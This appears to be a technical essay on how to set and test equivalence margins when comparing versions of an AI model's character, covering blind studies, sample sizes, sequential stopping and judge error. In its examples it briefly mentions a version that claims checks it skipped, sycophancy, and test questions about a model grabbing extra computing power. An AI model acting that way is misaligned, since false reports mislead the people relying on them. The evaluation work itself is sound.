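A company can look up the cost of a message sent to the wrong department, but not the cost of an assistant becoming slightly colder. Character here means the manner of a model's answers, such as how warm, frank or long-winded they are. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) similarly defines a personality trait as any characteristic that distinguishes one model's responses from another's and that people don't usually consider a capability.

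A change of character might matter because users notice it, because it changes what people do or what happens to them, because it exceeds the trait's ordinary variation, or because it affects traits people consider central to who someone is. An evaluator can set a numerical margin based on each of these reasons, but these margins often differ.

### What users notice

To measure whether users notice a change, the evaluator has to hide which version wrote each answer, because people who know that a model is new will look for differences. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold," "robotic" and "soulless," and suggests that their protest was grief at losing a particular model rather than a sober assessment of what the new ones could do. A blind test separates that grief from users' judgment of the answers.

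Suppose an evaluator wants a margin for warmth, which an automatic grader scores from 0 to 100. The evaluator writes system prompts that make the old version cooler in small steps and measures each step with the grader. Each participant reads ten answers from the unaltered version and ten from a cooler one, with no names and uniform formatting. They then read a third set of ten and say which of the two wrote it. If a share q of people notice the difference and everyone else guesses, the share of correct replies is q + (1 − q)/2, so q is twice the share of correct replies minus one. With 500 participants at each step, the results might be:

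| Difference in warmth | Correct replies | Estimated share who notice | Upper 95% limit for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 52% | 4% | 11% |
| 4 points | 56% | 12% | 19% |
| 6 points | 62% | 24% | 31% |
| 8 points | 71% | 42% | 49% |

The evaluator decided beforehand that a change is too small to matter if at most a fifth of users would notice it. The margin is therefore four points, the largest step at which the upper limit on that share stays below a fifth.

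That number depends on how much people read. Suppose warmth varies between answers with a standard deviation of 15, and a reader perceives it as accurately as the grader does. If the true difference were four points, this reader would pick the warmer version 57% of the time after reading one answer from each version, and 83% of the time after reading 25 from each. Real users may read far more. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default 451 days after GPT-4o's release, so someone who sent it ten messages a day could have read about 4,500 answers. To represent users like these, the evaluator should recruit people who know the old version well and let them use the unnamed version for a week or more.

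### How people reacted to real changes

Roughly half the users of Replika, an AI companion app, have a romantic relationship with their companion. In early 2023 the company abruptly removed erotic role play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) used the removal as a natural experiment and found that users felt their companion was no longer the same one. This feeling predicted how much they mourned it and how little they valued its replacement. An equivalence test on everyday conversation would probably have missed the change, because it would have left out erotic role play.

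The evidence on GPT-5 comes from a larger sample but is weaker. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (Shang and Liu, 2025) compared 937 Reddit comments from before the model's release with 21,474 from afterwards. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.479 to 0.435. The reported p-value of 0.031 implies a 95% interval for the fall of roughly 0.004 to 0.084, so the true change could be close to zero. The study used AI models as its primary research agents. In its data, GPT-5's replies had an average length of 8, against 1,018 for GPT-4o, and scored exactly zero for both warmth and formality, which suggests a failed measurement rather than unusually short replies.

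The complaints also covered several issues. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts from the protest (27%). Other users objected to losing a choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." No equivalence margin can address that objection, which would apply even if nobody could tell the two models apart. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) includes one comment that losing the old model felt like losing a companion and another that the new model struggled with reasoning, which is a complaint about competence.

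To turn such reactions into a margin, an evaluator would need to know how much the traits had changed, but the available measurements conflict. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 everyday prompts to many models and had a judge model compare each answer with GPT-4o's. Their measure, strength, equals the share of all comparisons in which the judge finds more of the trait in the new model, minus the share in which it finds more in GPT-4o. GPT-5-Chat, which users called cold, scored +0.26 for a friendlier tone and +0.15 for empathy, so by this measure it was warmer than GPT-4o.

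This has at least two possible explanations. The prompts came from a public site for comparing chatbots, and few would resemble a conversation with a companion. In the long conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran on the ChatGPT website, sycophancy fell by about half between the two models, and users may have experienced that as coldness. The reference model was also a snapshot from November 2024, not the later GPT-4o that people were using when GPT-5 arrived. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of that later version. So although the reactions are well documented, nobody can say how large a change produced them.

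### What people do or suffer

When a trait affects behaviour, the evaluator can derive the margin for the trait from the largest acceptable change in the behaviour. Suppose an operator randomly assigns users to versions that differ in sycophancy and asks the users questions they had earlier answered wrongly. For each extra 10 points of sycophancy on a 100-point scale, two more users in every 100 stick to their wrong answer. If the operator can accept at most one more in every 200, the margin is 2.5 points of sycophancy.

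Suffering is harder to trace to a trait. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were worse when users had little support through the transition. Some of the harm may therefore come from how a company handles a change, and a tighter margin would not prevent that harm. The paper also proposes that users feel a companion has gone when several of its most recognisable features change at once. If so, a new version could stay within the margin for each feature and still seem like a different companion.

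A margin based on consequences works only if the trait score predicts those consequences, and questionnaire scores may not. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models play 100 personas and fill in a standard personality questionnaire before and after a life event such as a divorce or a promotion. The personas also made choices in ten scenarios. Across eight models, changes in questionnaire scores hardly predicted changes in those choices, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105. An evaluator who showed that two versions give equivalent questionnaire answers would learn very little about whether they act alike.

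In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in coding assistants. They interrupted long programming sessions with questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge scored each answer from 0 (states personal preferences outright) to 3 (keeps fully to the manner of an assistant). Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost the same after real sessions as after meaningless filler of the same length, with a gap of −0.05. But it broke a rule to reply with a single command 17.5 percentage points more often after the real sessions. For software that depends on that rule, the margin should apply to how often the model breaks it.

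### Ordinary variation and the reliable change index

One way to allow for a trait's ordinary variation is the reliable change index, which Cacioli applied to test items. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed it for patients in therapy. If x₁ and x₂ are a patient's two scores, the calculation is:

- S_E = SD × √(1 − r)
- S_diff = √2 × S_E
- RCI = (x₂ − x₁)/S_diff

SD is the spread of scores across patients, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, roughly the correlation between two measurements when nobody has changed. S_E is the standard error of one score, and S_diff is the standard error of the difference between two scores. The cutoff is again ±1.96.

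Wang and colleagues had eight language models complete the questionnaire twice as the same personas, with no event in between. On a scale from one to five, trait scores moved by an average of 0.025 points for the steadiest model and 0.080 for the least steady. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, an average of 0.080 implies an S_diff of 0.10. (With a spread of about 0.7 between personas, that corresponds to a reliability of 0.99.) The threshold for a reliable change in the least steady model is therefore about 0.20 points. If a persona's extraversion rises from 3.2 to 3.5, the index is 0.3/0.10, or 3, so the change is reliable, while a rise from 3.2 to 3.3 gives an index of 1 and could easily be noise.

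For the steadiest model, the threshold is 0.06 points. The smallest possible change in a trait score on the questionnaire is 0.1, so any change would count as reliable. Averaging over 100 personas would lower even the less steady model's threshold to 0.02. Like other margins based on noise, these thresholds depend on the measurement and don't measure any effect on the user. Jacobson and Truax called a recovery clinically significant only if the change was reliable and the patient's score had also moved into the range of people without the disorder. The index is still useful as a lower limit for margins when judging single personas or prompts, because retest noise alone would often push the less steady model outside a margin well below 0.20.

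A more meaningful comparison is with how much people change. Wang and colleagues draw on research on human personality, which finds that major life events typically shift a trait by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.035 to 0.14 points on this questionnaire. Friends rarely think a promotion has made someone a different person, so a margin of 0.14 points has some intuitive appeal. But these figures are averages, and some people change far more than others. An update also reaches every user on the same day, whereas friends get used to a changed person gradually.

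Another candidate is the variation between a developer's past versions. For each trait, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference in strength between any two versions in a family:

| Trait | ChatGPT (3 versions) | Claude (4 versions) | Gemini (3 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| More factually correct | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
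| Average over 40 traits | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Setting the margin at the family's average change would give ChatGPT twice the tolerance of Claude simply because its character has been less stable, and each erratic update would widen the margin for the next. The rationale would be that users have lived through changes of that size, but they did not simply accept them. GPT-5-Chat, the first of the three ChatGPT versions, is from the generation whose arrival set off the protests. The averages also hide a great deal, as Gemini's friendliness shows.

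Strength also measures how consistently a difference appears, not how large it is. If a version adds one sentence to every answer and the judge always spots it, strength for verbosity is 1, the maximum. A margin in strength is therefore closest to a margin for noticing, with a judge model in place of users. If the judge picks a version in every comparison, a strength of 0.2 means it picks the new one 60% of the time.

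### Traits that seem central to who someone is

People weigh some changes more heavily than others when they judge whether someone is still the same person. In five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The Essential Moral Self*, asked participants about people who had undergone various mental changes and found that moral traits mattered most to identity. Memory also mattered, especially for personal and emotional events, while perception and basic cognition mattered least. If users judge models in the same way, a small loss of honesty could make a version seem more like a different assistant than a large change in verbosity would.

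This ranking doesn't supply a number, and "tighter" has no clear meaning when one trait is measured as a percentage and another as a score out of 100. An evaluator can set a margin on other grounds and then adjust it. For example, an operator that would accept ten more faulty results per 10,000 tasks from an ordinary bug might accept only five more from a version that lies about its work.

The consequences for users support such an adjustment. Users can see when an answer is long or curt and ask for something different, but they can't correct a falsehood they haven't recognised. They also rely on a model's honesty when they judge everything else about it, including its account of what it did.

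The experiments, however, were about people and mostly involved drastic changes, so they don't show that a one-point change in a rate of false claims affects perceived identity. The best-documented reactions to real updates were about intimacy at Replika and warmth at ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues draw on research suggesting that changes affecting relationships are especially damaging to perceived identity, so warmth may be as central as honesty for a companion. Halving a margin also takes about four times as much data, so an operator that tests honesty to a very tight margin may have to leave other traits untested.

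With a tight margin in both directions, a new version would also fail for being more honest. A one-sided margin avoids this, and it suits any trait where the people affected agree which direction is better. They don't always agree. For example, most safety researchers consider less flattery an improvement, but some of GPT-4o's users experienced it as a loss.

The choice of margins also depends on what the developer wants to claim. An operator may need only non-inferiority on honesty to replace the old version, but a developer who advertises the same character needs limits in both directions, because a large enough improvement is also a change.

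### The ±0.08 margin in ContextEcho

Ding and colleagues used an equivalence margin to test whether compaction, in which a coding tool condenses a long conversation to save space, restores the manner that an assistant loses over a session. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the gap between real sessions and filler changed by −0.03 points on the scale from 0 to 3, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.019. The interval lies inside the margin of ±0.08, so they conclude that compaction does not meaningfully reset or amplify the drift.

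The paper calls this margin pre-specified but gives no reason for its size. It lists 15 preregistration documents, but none has a title that refers to the analysis of all 57 sessions. The margin of 0.08 allows about eight in every 100 answers to move one step on the scale, for instance from fully to mostly assistant-like. That is small compared with the 0.30 that the paper counts as drift when it compares models.

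The margin looks larger when compared with the drift in these sessions, which averaged 0.165 points. A complete reset would lower the gap by that amount, about twice the margin. The result therefore rules out a complete reset, but not a partial one that removes 0.074 points, or 45% of the average drift. A margin of half the effect is defensible for claiming that compaction doesn't cure drift, but it is too wide for claiming that compaction makes no difference.

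The verdict also depends on a single judge model. When five judges scored the same kind of material, their average gaps ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, a spread more than three times the margin. Comparing scores before and after compaction cancels any constant bias in the judge. But if different judges' scores conflict on whether the manner drifts at all, it is unclear what a margin of 0.08 on one judge's scale means for users.

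### Margins for honesty, warmth and verbosity

Suppose an operator runs an assistant that does office work and chats with staff. It could set these margins:

| Trait | Measure | Margin | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Share of tasks in which the version claims a check that the logs show it skipped (old version: 2%) | A rise of less than 0.5 points, with no limit on a fall | One false claim in ten lets a faulty result through, and the operator accepts fewer than five more faulty results in 10,000 tasks |
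| Warmth | Grader's score from 0 to 100 | ±4 points | In the blind study, at most a fifth of users notice four points, and users object to changes both ways |
| Verbosity | Average length of the new version's answers divided by the old version's | 0.8 to 1.25 | A 200-word answer grows to at most 250 words, about 12 seconds more reading, and users can ask for shorter answers |

The margin for honesty is based on consequences, and is half a point, reduced from one because honesty is a central trait. A margin based on what users notice would have been much looser, because few users read the logs. For verbosity, that approach would have given a tighter margin, since most people would notice answers that were consistently a quarter longer. The operator has decided that this doesn't matter when it takes only a few seconds of their time. A customer that pays by the word would disagree, since its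 bill could rise by 25%, and might insist on an upper limit of 1.05.

The margin for warmth is the least secure, because it depends on ten answers and a threshold of a fifth. If the same model also served as a companion, the operator would need a new study with regular users and their typical conversations, and would probably set a tighter margin.

### Whose judgement it is

A blind study can estimate how many users notice a four-point change, but people have to judge whether a fifth is too many and whether to give every user equal weight. A margin based on the average user gives little weight to the minority who are deeply attached to the old version, although they are the most likely to suffer from a change. Giving them a veto would let them hold back improvements for everyone else, including reductions in flattery that may protect some of them too.

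Developers have the models and the data, but they also benefit from a wide margin. For warmth and verbosity, the people who use the model every day have the best claim to set the margin, and a developer could ask a panel of them before it trains the new version. Honesty also affects people who may never use the model, such as a client who receives a report or a patient whose notes a model summarised, so a regulator or professional body may be better placed to represent them. These groups do not have to agree on one margin. If the developer publishes the whole table from the blind study, the maker of a companion app can choose a margin of two points, the maker of a coding tool can choose eight, and both can test the same new version against their own margin.

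## How many prompts and repeats the test needs

After justifying a margin, an evaluator still has to check that the study can show equivalence within it. With the earlier warmth scores, two identical versions would pass the equivalence test 98% of the time with 400 prompts, but only 28% with 100. A short calculation gives the number of prompts needed for any desired power, and shows when an equivalence claim isn't feasible.

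### The sample-size formula

Suppose the true difference is zero and the per-prompt differences have variance V. With n prompts, the standard error (SE) is √(V/n). The versions pass if the observed difference is more than z₁₋α standard errors inside both ends of the margin ±Δ, where z₁₋α is 1.645 for tests at the 5% level. Its absolute value must therefore be less than Δ − z₁₋α × SE.

Chance can push the observed difference past either limit. If the evaluator accepts a total probability β of missing equivalence, each side gets β/2, so each limit has to be z₁₋β⁄₂ standard errors from zero:

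- Δ − z₁₋α × SE = z₁₋β⁄₂ × SE

Replacing SE with √(V/n) and solving for n gives:

- n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β⁄₂)² × V/Δ²

For 80% power, z₁₋β⁄₂ is 1.282, so n is 8.56 × V/Δ². *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the usual starting point for this kind of planning in language-model evaluation, gives the matching formula for detecting a difference, with a multiplier of 7.85. Showing equivalence within three points therefore takes about 9% more prompts than detecting a three-point difference. A non-inferiority claim can fail on only one side, which lowers the multiplier to 6.18.

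Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* calculates how many questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are needed to show that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. It gives 962 questions for a margin of three points, 2,164 for two and 8,656 for one. These numbers are too low for the intended 80% power, because the calculation uses the multiplier for a non-inferiority test, which gives an equivalence test only 60% power. The corrected numbers are about 1,330, 3,000 and 12,000.

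The number of questions needed depends more on how often the versions disagree than on how hard the questions are. When each version gives one right-or-wrong answer per question and their accuracy is equal, V is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. Typical values in the paper are 14% for MMLU and 4.8% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, so GPQA needs about a third as many questions for the same margin.

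### When the true difference isn't zero

Two versions rarely match exactly, and any true difference uses up part of the margin. Lakens notes that the exact sample size then has to come from an iterative calculation. Unless the true difference δ is close to zero, though, only the nearer limit matters, and n is about 6.18 × V/(Δ − δ)². For MMLU with a margin of two points, this gives:

| True difference | Questions needed for 80% power |
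|---|---|
| 0 points | 3,000 |
| 1 point | 8,700 |
| 1.5 points | 35,000 |
| 1.9 points | 870,000 |

If the true difference is two points, the versions should fail, and more data only makes the test better at failing them. An evaluator who plans for a true difference of zero and collects 3,000 answers has only a 43% chance of showing equivalence if the difference is actually one point. If past updates have usually moved a trait by about a point, it is safer to plan for a difference of that size.

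### An audit with 198 questions

In 2026, *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* used equivalence tests to check whether changes in how researchers obtain a model's confidence alter its calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with a margin of 0.015 fixed in advance, all three comparisons were inconclusive. For one of them, a change of temperature, the interval excluded zero, which showed the direction of the difference but not whether it was large enough to matter.

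By this formula, 198 questions give 80% power only if the standard deviation of the per-question differences is at most 0.07. Above about 0.13, the test could not show equivalence even if the observed difference were exactly zero. Yet raising the confidence in one wrong answer from 70% to 80% changes that question's Brier score by 0.15. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the audit would have needed about 860 questions for the same power.

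The same paper did show equivalence when it tested whether calibration gets worse if an API returns only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The margin was 0.02 on a different calibration measure, and the observed differences were at most 0.00006. An evaluation set that is large enough for one comparison can therefore be much too small for another.

### More prompts or more repeats

The variance of the per-prompt differences has two parts. Versions may really differ by more on some prompts than on others, and each answer also contains random noise. If the real differences have a standard deviation of ω across prompts, each answer has noise with a standard deviation of σ, and each version answers every prompt K times, then:

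- V = ω² + 2σ²/K

The noise counts twice because both versions contribute it. Repeats reduce the noise but not the real variation between prompts.

For example, a test of refusal rates might have a margin of three points and 80% power. This example assumes that ω is 8 points and σ is 40 points, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer when a version refuses a prompt 80% of the time.

| Repeats per prompt | V | Prompts | Answers per version |
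|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 + 3,200 | 3,106 | 3,106 |
| 5 | 64 + 640 | 670 | 3,350 |
| 20 | 64 + 160 | 214 | 4,280 |
| 100 | 64 + 32 | 92 | 9,200 |

Increasing the repeats per prompt from one to five reduces the number of prompts needed by more than 2,400 and adds only 244 answers per version. Going from five to twenty removes another 456 prompts but adds 930 answers per version. Even with unlimited repeats, the evaluator would need 61 prompts because of the real variation between prompts.

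If writing and checking a new prompt costs c times as much as one answer, the total cost is lowest when the number of repeats, K, is about (σ/ω) × √c. Here σ/ω is 5, so five repeats are best if a prompt costs the same as an answer, and twenty are best if it costs 16 times as much. Software can generate prompts cheaply, but a carefully reviewed question about accepting human oversight may cost far more than 16 answers.

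Repeats are less useful for estimating one model's score than for comparing two versions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that asking each MMLU question three times, instead of using those calls for more questions and other wordings, made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Most of the variance came from differences in question difficulty. A paired comparison removes the difficulty that both versions share, so noise makes up more of the remaining variance.

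Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, because the model may behave differently at that setting and the noise can turn into variation between prompts. For example, a version that would refuse a prompt 60% of the time at its normal temperature may always refuse it at zero, and no number of repeats will recover the 60%. If the first token of the answer determines how it is scored and the provider reveals that token's probabilities, the evaluator can use those instead of sampled answers, which removes the noise without changing the temperature.

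The evaluator can estimate σ from how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary. Subtracting 2σ²/K from the observed variance of the per-prompt differences then gives ω². The evaluator can estimate both numbers before the new version exists by using earlier comparisons between versions on the same prompts, although an unusual update may have a larger ω than previous updates.

### Paraphrases of one question

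Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest and had another model phrase each one six ways, giving 180 prompts. If an update makes a version more likely to grab extra computing power in one scenario, the change will probably appear in all six wordings. The 180 prompts therefore contain less information than 180 separate questions would.

With m wordings per question, the variance of the average difference is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the formula gives, where ρ is the correlation between the differences for two wordings of the same question. In the example with twenty repeats, if the true difference is the same for every wording of a question, ρ is 64/224, or 0.29, and the factor for six wordings is 2.4. An evaluator who writes 36 questions in six wordings each has 216 prompts, which would be enough if they were independent, but they give only as much precision as about 89 independent prompts.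 Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 points instead of 1.6. Two versions whose true difference is three points would then pass about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

If every question has the same number of wordings, the simplest remedy is to average the differences within each question and run the test on those 36 averages. A clustered standard error also works when the numbers are unequal. To calculate it, the evaluator subtracts the overall mean from every per-prompt difference, adds up the results within each question, squares each total and sums the squares. The square root of that sum, divided by the number of prompts, is the standard error. Kaplan uses a third option, bootstrapping whole questions instead of single prompts. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) extend clustered standard errors to non-inferiority tests on measures such as the F1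 score, and show how to plan the sample size from pilot data.

The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that the clustered standard error for one model's score was three times the ordinary one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small model on sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of its score from one set to the next was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. With the ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

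Resampling whole templates raised that to 85%, well short of 95%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Clustering methods need a reasonable number of separate questions, and extra wordings can't replace them. These results are for single scores, however. When two versions are compared, any difficulty a template causes for both cancels out, so the evaluator should estimate ρ from the differences between their scores, where it is often lower.

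### Errors that more prompts can't reduce

If a study uses only one judge model and one set of instructions for it, adding prompts does not average out the effect of those choices. Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. In the safety data, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

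Judge bias that affects both versions' scores equally cancels when the evaluator compares them. But if a judge scores one version higher for its style, the measured difference will be biased, and adding prompts won't remove that bias. The evaluator can check for this by having a second and third judge score a sample of the answers.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Evaluators who see results as they arrive may be tempted to stop as soon as the versions pass, which raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose a new version's refusal rate has fallen by exactly three percentage points, and the evaluator tests for non-inferiority with a three-point margin. Testing once gives a 5% chance of a false pass. Testing five times, evenly spaced through the run, and stopping at the first pass raises that chance to about 13%, because random variation could produce a pass at any of the five tests.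 With two-sided margins, the versions can't pass the earliest tests because the confidence interval is still too wide, but later tests still add risk.

Frequent checking makes false findings much more common. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

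In a group sequential design, the evaluator accounts for the extra looks at the data by fixing their number in advance and using a stricter threshold at each. For example, the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* uses a level of 0.0221 at each of three looks to keep the overall two-sided false-positive rate at 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to model evaluations and includes a rule for stopping once the difference is within an equivalence margin. To show equivalence, the whole confidence interval, adjusted for the repeated looks, has to be inside the margin, not just the observed difference.

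These designs don't always save data. In the refusal example with five repeats, three looks would raise the maximum from 670 prompts to about 840. If the versions are identical, the test can't pass at the first look and passes at the second about half the time, so it uses close to 700 prompts on average. The savings come mainly when the versions clearly differ and the evaluator can give up early.

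Drug researchers also use the first stage to correct their planned sample size. Koenig, Wolfsegger and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive two-stage bioequivalence trials with early stopping and sample size re-estimation*, propose a design that combines p-values from two stages. It controls the error rate even if researchers change the sample size after seeing the first-stage results. This would suit a model evaluator who had to guess how noisy the scores would be.

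Other methods let the evaluator check the results after every answer. They work like a gambler betting against the claim that the versions differ by at least the margin. If that claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. Koobs and Koning develop equivalence tests of this kind, and Richter and colleagues use a related approach to detect behavioural change. Khosravi and Huo's method for ranking models also works this way, and it keeps the chance of ever making a false statement within the chosen error rate, however often the evaluator checks. These methods need more data, however. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that detecting differences on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, takes 2.15 times as many questions with continuous monitoring as with a single test.

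A simpler rule for most version comparisons is to stop collecting prompts when the estimate is precise enough, rather than when the test reaches a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes this approach with a Bayesian method. An evaluator using TOST can collect prompts in random order until the standard error falls to Δ/2.93, which is about one point for a three-point margin, and then run the test once. Random order matters because if a file starts with easy prompts, stopping early would leave an unrepresentative sample.

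## Checking that the test could have detected a change

If a grader gives nearly every answer the same score, any two versions will pass an equivalence test. Adding prompts only makes it easier to pass, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without making the grader more responsive to change. Such a study lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if there is one.

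An insensitive measure favours a claim of sameness, because it makes the versions look more alike than they are. When an evaluator is testing for a difference, it may hide a real change, but it doesn't raise the risk of reporting a change that didn't happen. The European Medicines Agency therefore considers assay sensitivity critical for equivalence and non-inferiority comparisons, and warns that these comparisons can be uninterpretable if assay sensitivity is questionable. Even unsystematic faults can hide a difference. For example, if patients in both groups of a trial forget half their pills, the two drugs will look more similar than they are.

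The agency wants sponsors to plan the check in the trial protocol. If the trial has a placebo group, sponsors can check directly, because the established drug should beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. Without a placebo group, they have to show that the patients, the missing data and the response to the established drug resemble those of earlier trials. Model evaluators have an easier task, since they can often make a worse version of the model deliberately and see whether the test detects the difference.

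### How an imperfect judge shrinks a difference

Many evaluators use another language model as the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of answers showing a behaviour that it marks as showing it, and its specificity is the share of the other answers that it correctly leaves unmarked. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, an evaluator can estimate both from a set of answers that people have also labelled. If the true rate of the behaviour is θ, then:

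- judged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, and the old version complies with 10% of harmful requests. The judge correctly flags 8.5% of all responses as compliant and wrongly flags another 13.5%, so the measured rate is 22.0%. If the new version complies with 14%, the measured rate is 24.8%, and the measured difference is 2.8 points instead of the true 4.

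Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge with the same error rates for both models multiplies every difference by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Here J is 0.70, which shrinks a true difference outside the three-point margin to a judged difference inside it. The versions should fail the equivalence test, but they would pass about 10% of the time with 10,000 answers from each version and about 95% of the time with a million from each. With a perfect judge, they would almost never pass at either sample size.

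The evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the margin by J as well. The judged difference of 2.8 points then falls outside the reduced margin of 2.1 points. At these rates, testing against the smaller margin takes about four times as many answers as a perfect judge would need. The evaluator also has to allow for uncertainty in J.

The correction fails if the judge has different error rates on the two versions. Suppose the new version words its harmful answers more politely, and the judge catches only 65% of them instead of 85%. The measured rate is then 22.0% for both versions, and the four-point difference disappears. Fiedler found a larger distortion on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and applying the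 same correction to both widened the false gap to 33 points.

A scorer with good overall accuracy can still have different error rates in the conditions being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked an automatic scorer across six ways of prompting models about things that don't exist. Its overall F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. For one pair of prompts, the scorer measured a difference of 9.3 points, while a separate model rater measured 2.3. Two versions of one model are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but the evaluator still needs human labels for a sample of answers from each version to check that the scorer's error rates are similar.

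### Null tests

The first check is a null test, which compares two samples from the same version. The true difference is zero, so only about 1 in 20 of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. If many more do, the standard errors are too small or something other than the version differs between the runs.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) is built around such checks. It tests whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. Claude Sonnet 5 rated answers to 220 prompts on a scale from one to seven, and Kaplan compared each altered model with the average of two samples from the original. For the original Qwen2.5-7B, the second sample scored 0.05 points lower than the first (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08).

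Another null test checked the software. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. The strict acceptance rule leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so any real difference in quality points to a fault in the implementation. This test exposed two defects during development. In the final study, the measured difference was +0.05 for Qwen and −0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B, with an interval for Llama from −0.27 to −0.01. The Llama result is within the study's margin of ±0.3 but significantly below zero, and Kaplan could not determine the cause.

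*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) runs a null test on judges by giving them two identical answers and counting how often they prefer one. Passing this test doesn't establish assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference, because a judge that gives every answer a seven would also pass. In the paper's main study, a judge passed the null test but missed the separate standard for usefulness.

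Null tests also can't reveal the shrinkage caused by judge error, because the true difference is zero and multiplying it by J still gives zero. In the study of behavioural drift described earlier, Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model it rates, since its biases cancel when they are the same before and after a change. That is true of a constant bias, such as a fixed number of false alarms, but the factor J still shrinks the measured difference even if the judge treats both versions exactly alike.

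### Positive controls of graded strength

To check that the test can detect a real change, the evaluator needs positive controls, which are comparisons with versions known to differ. A series of controls with differences of increasing size is better than a single drastic example, because a difference far beyond the margin shows only that the measure responds at all, while one just beyond it shows whether the test can detect the smallest difference that matters.

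A simple control is to replace 3% of the old version's answers, choosing only harmless ones, with answers that people have marked as harmful. The measured rate should rise by three percentage points with a perfect judge, or by 2.1 with a judge that has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. This tests whether the judge detects harmful answers, but not whether the prompts provoke them. Running the test on a version retrained to behave worse checks both, although the evaluator can't know in advance exactly how much worse that version will be.

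In the study of cheaper models, Kaplan used two controls that skip the network's later layers. They had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in an earlier experiment, and Kaplan registered those figures as predictions. The measured losses were 1.07 and 1.67 points. They were in the predicted order but much larger, which Kaplan attributes to sampling answers at random and adding harder problems.

Before the run, Kaplan set a margin of ±0.3, the smallest difference of practical interest. Storing Qwen's weights at 4-bit precision changed the average rating by +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12, so that copy counts as equivalent to the original. The average rating fell by 0.70 points for a 3-bit copy of Qwen and by 1.84 for a 3-bit copy of Llama. The 4-bit finding applies only to the average over all prompts, because the interval for Chinese prose alone ran from −0.42 to +0.10, which is too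 wide to show equivalence.

These controls show that the ratings respond to serious damage. But both lost more than three times the margin, and even the 3-bit copy of Qwen lost more than twice the margin. A control that lost about 0.4 points would have given stronger support to the 4-bit result.

### Scoring the same answers twice

A judge may give the same answer a different score on a second reading. When Kaplan had the judge rate a fifth of Qwen's answers again, 86% of the new ratings matched the originals and the rest were within one point. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8% of the variance in the comparisons, and most of the remaining variance came from the models' randomness, so using more prompts would improve precision much more than using a more consistent judge.

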